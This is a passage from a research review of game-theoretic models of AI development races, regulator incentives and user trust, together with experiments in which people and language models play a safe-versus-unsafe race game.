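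The government can pay regulators in two ways. A bounty rewards them only for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant" incentive pays them every time, unless the government discovers unsafe work that they missed. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator's profit per company is:

| Companies are | Bounty: careful | Bounty: careless | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
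| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because a careful regulator deters companies from unsafe work, so it has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. In this example, the bounty is also too small to cover the cost of care even when every company is unsafe. A bounty above 1.67 would cover the cost in that case, but it would not solve the first problem.

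Vigilant payments make it worthwhile for regulators to be careful when companies are conditional, provided the payment exceeds the extra cost of 1. But if companies become safe regardless, a careless regulator earns 1.2 while a careful one earns 0.2, so regulators grow lax and unsafe work can return.

A government regulator with the same 60% detection rate would make the whole dilemma zone safe, but it would also punish unsafe work in the innovation zone. Private regulators punish less of that work because they stop investing where they cannot deter companies. Bova and colleagues count this as an advantage of the market, but it becomes a drawback if harm to outsiders makes unsafe work undesirable in the innovation zone too. They find that over-regulation is no longer an important concern once such harm is large enough.

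The scheme also relies on a government that can find some of the breaches regulators miss, so Bova and colleagues present private regulators as an addition to public monitoring. They also suggest that private regulators could enforce voluntary commitments, since better detection would make those commitments more credible.

### Users and the media

Users can put pressure on regulators as well. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three populations: users who adopt an AI system or refuse it, developers who make it safe or unsafe, and regulators who enforce the rules or don't. A regulator receives funding of 4 whenever a user adopts the system. Enforcement costs money and brings in no extra funding, so regulators always do better by not enforcing, however severe the penalty for developers.

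Rewarding regulators for each unsafe developer they catch has the same problem as bounties. Once all developers are safe, regulators have no rewards to earn, so enforcement lapses and unsafe development returns. In some simulations, this cycle never ends.

Alternatively, users can adopt AI only if the regulator has a good record, so that a lax regulator loses its funding. When developers are safe and users follow this rule, a strict regulator earns 4 minus the cost of enforcement, and a lax one earns nothing. A regulator therefore does better by being strict when enforcement costs 0.5, but not when it costs 5. Alalawi and colleagues find that safe development and trust spread only at the lower cost. At the higher cost, users who follow the rule can end up worse off if unsafe AI would still have been of some use to them.

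In this model, developers do not race for a prize. Skipping safety saves them 0.5 and exposes them to a penalty of 1.5, so a strict regulator easily deters them. A prize on the scale of an early DSAIR race would be much larger than both amounts. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture competition between AI companies.

Users also need a way to learn how regulators perform. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators. Accurate reporting on developers acts as soft regulation. Users avoid unsafe products, developers make safe ones, and regulators stop enforcing because they are no longer needed. When commentators report on regulators instead, formal enforcement continues. The paper also has language models play the four roles, much as *Do LLMs trust AI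 regulation?* (2025) did with three.

Commentators have their own interests too. If all users follow their advice, investigating pays when

p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I,

where p_w is the chance that a careless report is wrong, b_I the reputation gained from a correct report, c_w the reputation lost from a wrong one and c_I the cost of investigating. If careless reports are wrong half the time, an investigation costing 5 is worthwhile only when b_I and c_w add up to more than 10. At a cost of 0.5, they need only exceed 1.

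In all these models, users decide only once whether to adopt. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) lets users deal with the same developer repeatedly and defines trust as checking less often. A developer that sells unsafe AI to a user who always checks makes one sale and loses the customer. But checking costs money, so once developers are safe, users gain by checking less. Against users who never check, safe development pays only if the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of making it safe.

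Bashir and colleagues find three long-run outcomes: users refuse unsafe AI, adopt unsafe AI, or adopt safe AI. The last outcome requires a penalty above the cost of safety, and checks cheap enough for users to keep making them at least occasionally.

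## Whether people and language models race as the models assume

The simulated developers in DSAIR copy whoever earns more, and the policy advice drawn from the model depends on how reliably they do so. In 2026, one study had paid volunteers play nearly the same race, and a later study had language models play it.

### A race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online pool of research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played one race against a stranger, with both acting as companies competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, the two players chose SAFE or UNSAFE at the same time and then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. As in the earlier worked example, each player earned 1 per round if both played SAFE and 2 if both played UNSAFE. If they chose differently, the UNSAFE player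 earned 2.4 and the SAFE player earned 0.6.

A SAFE move advanced a player by 1 step and an UNSAFE move by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds in expectation. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers faced no setback, so a player who chose UNSAFE in all but one round would keep the round earnings if the rival finished ahead. A player who chose UNSAFE in every round always won or tied, and so always faced the maximum risk.

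Total payoffs are the natural measure because moving faster does not shorten this race. On average, two always-safe (AS) players earn 59 each and two always-unsafe (AU) players earn 68(1 − p_r) each, where p_r is the maximum risk. Two players therefore do better if both play AS than if both play AU when p_r is above about 13%. AS becomes risk-dominant over AU at about 66%. The risk levels of 10%, 60% and 90% therefore fall in the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones, respectively. A population choosing only between AS and AU should be mostly UNSAFE at 10% and 60% but mostly SAFE at 90%.

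### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the results supported neither. They expected participants to play safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, participants played UNSAFE 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk to affect how they played. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70, but this choice did not predict UNSAFE play.

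The researchers added the 10% level later, after noticing that many people opened with UNSAFE and then responded to their rival. People chose UNSAFE more often at this level, 64.0% of the time, and the difference from each of the other two levels was just statistically significant (p = 0.049). But the researchers ran the three levels on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, neither higher level differs significantly from 10%.

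The other findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that the planned tests had failed. Their fullest regression gives these estimates:

| Predictor of an UNSAFE move | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival played UNSAFE last round | 0.607 | 1.83 | 0.002 |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 | 0.74 | 0.048 |
| Player's own first move was UNSAFE | 0.217 | 1.24 | below 0.1 |

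The rival's last move is the strongest of these predictors, though the size of its estimated effect depends on the method. In a second regression that gives each pair its own baseline level of UNSAFE play, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs in how often they generally played UNSAFE.

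The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. The coefficient of −0.296 on position applies only when both players had just played SAFE. After adding the interaction terms to it, the coefficient is −0.08 if only the rival had just played UNSAFE and 0.17 to 0.21 if the player had, so in the second case being ahead goes with more UNSAFE play. A regression without interactions finds no significant effect of position.

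Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, since each move depends on the whole history of the race. They recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but every participant had a rival and the same incentive to win. The experiment therefore does not measure how much of the UNSAFE play was due to competition.

### A strategy that opens with an unsafe move

To interpret the results, the researchers built an evolutionary model with four strategies. Three of them, AS, AU and CS, also appear in DSAIR. CS starts SAFE and then copies its rival, while the fourth strategy, CAS ("conditionally antisocial safe"), starts UNSAFE and then does the same.

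Unconditional safety (AS) is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a player facing AS does better with CAS. The CAS player plays UNSAFE once and SAFE from then on, and wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one UNSAFE move carries a 10% chance of a setback. The CAS player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for each player when both play AS.

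CS does well at 90% because the setback rule does not apply to losers. When CS meets AU, it loses half a step in the first round, matches AU's speed afterwards and finishes second. It keeps about 16.6 units, while AU wins the prize but, because it risks a setback, has an expected payoff of only 11.8. This reason for CS's success is less reassuring, since a real developer that had cut corners could still cause an accident after losing the race.

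The model's reference setting has a selection intensity of β = 2, which makes players almost certain to copy anyone who earns noticeably more. Its predictions, given in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), differ greatly from what people did.

| Maximum risk | Commonest strategy in the model | UNSAFE play predicted at β = 2 | UNSAFE play by people |
|---|---|---|---|
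| 10% | AU | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | CAS | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | CS | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The model predicts that UNSAFE play collapses between 60% and 90%, but people's behaviour hardly changed over that range. To fit the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to lower β to 0.01 and make random strategy changes more frequent. At β = 0.01, a player has a 52% chance of copying someone who earns 10 units more and a 62% chance of copying someone who earns 50 units more.

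The researchers attribute the weak selection to noise, meaning that people make mistakes and differ from one another but the strategic structure of the race stays the same. They may be right, but the model's fit is weak evidence for this. If β were zero, payoffs would have no influence and the model would predict 50% UNSAFE play at every risk level, which is close to what people did at risks of 60% and 90%. The researchers also chose the four strategies after seeing the data and fitted the model to only three risk levels.

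Inexperience is another possible explanation. The evolutionary model describes where a population ends up after much copying, but participants played one race and never learned how other pairs had fared, so they could not copy more successful players. A test closer to the model would let people play many races and see what others earned.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the two-player race in August 2026 with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. The first column of figures below covers the opening five rounds at all risk levels, and the other columns show rates at each maximum risk where the study reports them.

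| Player | First five rounds | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| People | 56% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |

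The Gemini models played SAFE more often as the risk rose, but they still played UNSAFE more than half the time at 90% risk. The two GPT models showed no consistent response to risk. Claude Opus 5 played UNSAFE almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. It played UNSAFE 33% of the time overall, which suggests that it mostly played SAFE at 60% risk too. If so, at every risk level it usually made the choice that earns both players the most, whereas players in the evolutionary model do not make that choice at 60%.

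Playing against a copy probably made the races safer, because two copies of a predictable model tend to make the same move and so rarely exploit each other. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, which covers over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models, found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy. Races between different models could be less safe.

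Players with similar average rates can also choose their moves differently. GPT-5.4-nano's rate is within two points of the human rate, but when Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. It accounted for 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, which played much more safely than people.

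Most of the models also played far more uniformly than people. A clustering algorithm sorted the opening five rounds into eleven patterns of moves and positions, leaving 13% of cases unsorted. People showed all eleven patterns, Claude Opus 5 showed only two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, since about half of its races matched no pattern.

This comparison somewhat overstates how much more varied people are, because it sets 340 individuals against 60 records of a single model given the same instructions. A mixture of the seven models would look much more varied. Still, *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reports a similar narrowness in a number-choosing task, where the language model favoured the same popular numbers as people but picked the others much less often. The problem may grow as models improve, since *LLM Agents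 as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that more capable models behave more deterministically.

### More players and different wording

In DSAIR, adding teams makes it harder for safety to spread. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played UNSAFE 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size, but this is a poor test because each combination of model, group size and risk had only ten races, and the round payoffs also changed with group size. More players shared the same income while the cost of safety stayed at 1, so if everyone plays SAFE, each player gains 0.33 per round in a three-player race and loses 0.2 in a five-player one.

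GPT-5-nano did show something like the fear of falling behind. Without any added personality, it played UNSAFE 33.1% of the time when it was last and 19.7% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the instructions described a risk-seeking executive, the pattern reversed, and it played UNSAFE 50.2% of the time when last and 63.2% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from selection, since a player that often chooses UNSAFE is more likely to be in the lead. The same selection effect could explain why, among people who had just played UNSAFE, those who were ahead were more likely to play it again.

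Changing the description from the most cautious executive to the most risk-seeking one raised UNSAFE play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the gamble chosen before the race had practically no correlation with UNSAFE play (r = −0.015). The two measures are not equivalent, because the gamble measures a person's existing attitude, while the description is an instruction that the model reads during the race.

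Even changes that left the payoffs the same could affect play. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues presented the race to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, through eight different stories, with the two actions labeled P and Q. Changing the story shifted UNSAFE play by up to 34 points when P stood for SAFE, but had no effect when Q did.

### Whether the models could follow the race

A language model can name a valid move without being able to work out its consequences, so Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the rules and collected 685 answers.

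| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

During a race, the software keeps score and gives the model the current state, so these errors don't necessarily mean that the model loses track of who is ahead. They matter more for planning, because a model that cannot update the state or calculate an expected payoff is unlikely to be weighing the prize against the risk.

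Pham and colleagues argue that researchers should establish this kind of understanding before interpreting a model's behaviour as strategic. Yet Qwen2.5-7B is not among the seven models they compare with people, and they report no comprehension audit for any of the seven. Larger models may well have done better. Claude Opus 5's choices did respond sharply to the stated risk, but a simple rule such as "play SAFE when the risk sounds high" would produce the same pattern.

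### Language models as users, developers and regulators

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (April 2025) used two language models that are now old, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Copies of the same language model played a user, a developer and a regulator. The payoffs came from the model by Alalawi and colleagues. In that model, making users' trust depend on the regulator's record supports safe development only when enforcement is cheap.

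GPT-4o and Mistral Large departed from this prediction in opposite directions. In single-round games, conditional trust led GPT-4o's agents towards adoption, safe development and strict regulation, even when enforcement was expensive. It led Mistral Large's agents to refusal, unsafe development and lax regulation, even when enforcement was cheap.

In ten-round games, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among Mistral Large's agents dipped and then recovered. Describing the personality of one of the three agents made the two models behave more alike, and they mostly converged on distrust and unsafe development.

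The researchers hypothesize that the models absorbed public distrust of AI companies and regulators from their training data. They compare choosing a language model to choosing which population to recruit for a human experiment. The results come from only two models and are opposite in direction, so they give little basis for advising a regulator.

### What language-model agents can add

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that simulated participants allow experiments that would be impractical or unethical with people. A race lasting hundreds of rounds, or one in which dozens of developers negotiate safety pledges in writing, would be expensive to run with volunteers. Language models can also respond to a written policy without a modeller first turning it into a fixed strategy such as AS or CAS. This makes them useful for pilot studies,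 which can reveal ambiguous instructions or strategies the modellers had overlooked.

Language models are much less reliable as substitutes for people. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), they cooperate more often than people in versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the game that arises in much of the dilemma zone. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that models did well in games of the prisoner's dilemma type but poorly in games that require coordination. A high-risk race is a coordination problem, so if a model fails to settle on safety there, the cause could be its poor coordination rather than the incentives.

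Cimpeanu and colleagues found that the pattern of connections between simulated developers can change how much unsafe work occurs. But *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports that such agents behaved similarly in networks and in well-mixed groups, and responded less than people to what others did. If language model agents replaced the simulated developers, the network effect could disappear for reasons unrelated to AI companies.

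If companies let AI agents decide on testing or release, the behaviour of those agents matters in its own right. Their uniformity would be a practical concern, because many companies using the same model might all cut corners in the same situation. Studying this would require testing the models and instructions that companies actually use, and running races between different models. The agents would also need to see what others earn and be able to change strategy between races. Neither the 2025 study nor the 2026 one included this kind of copying, which drives every result in DSAIR.
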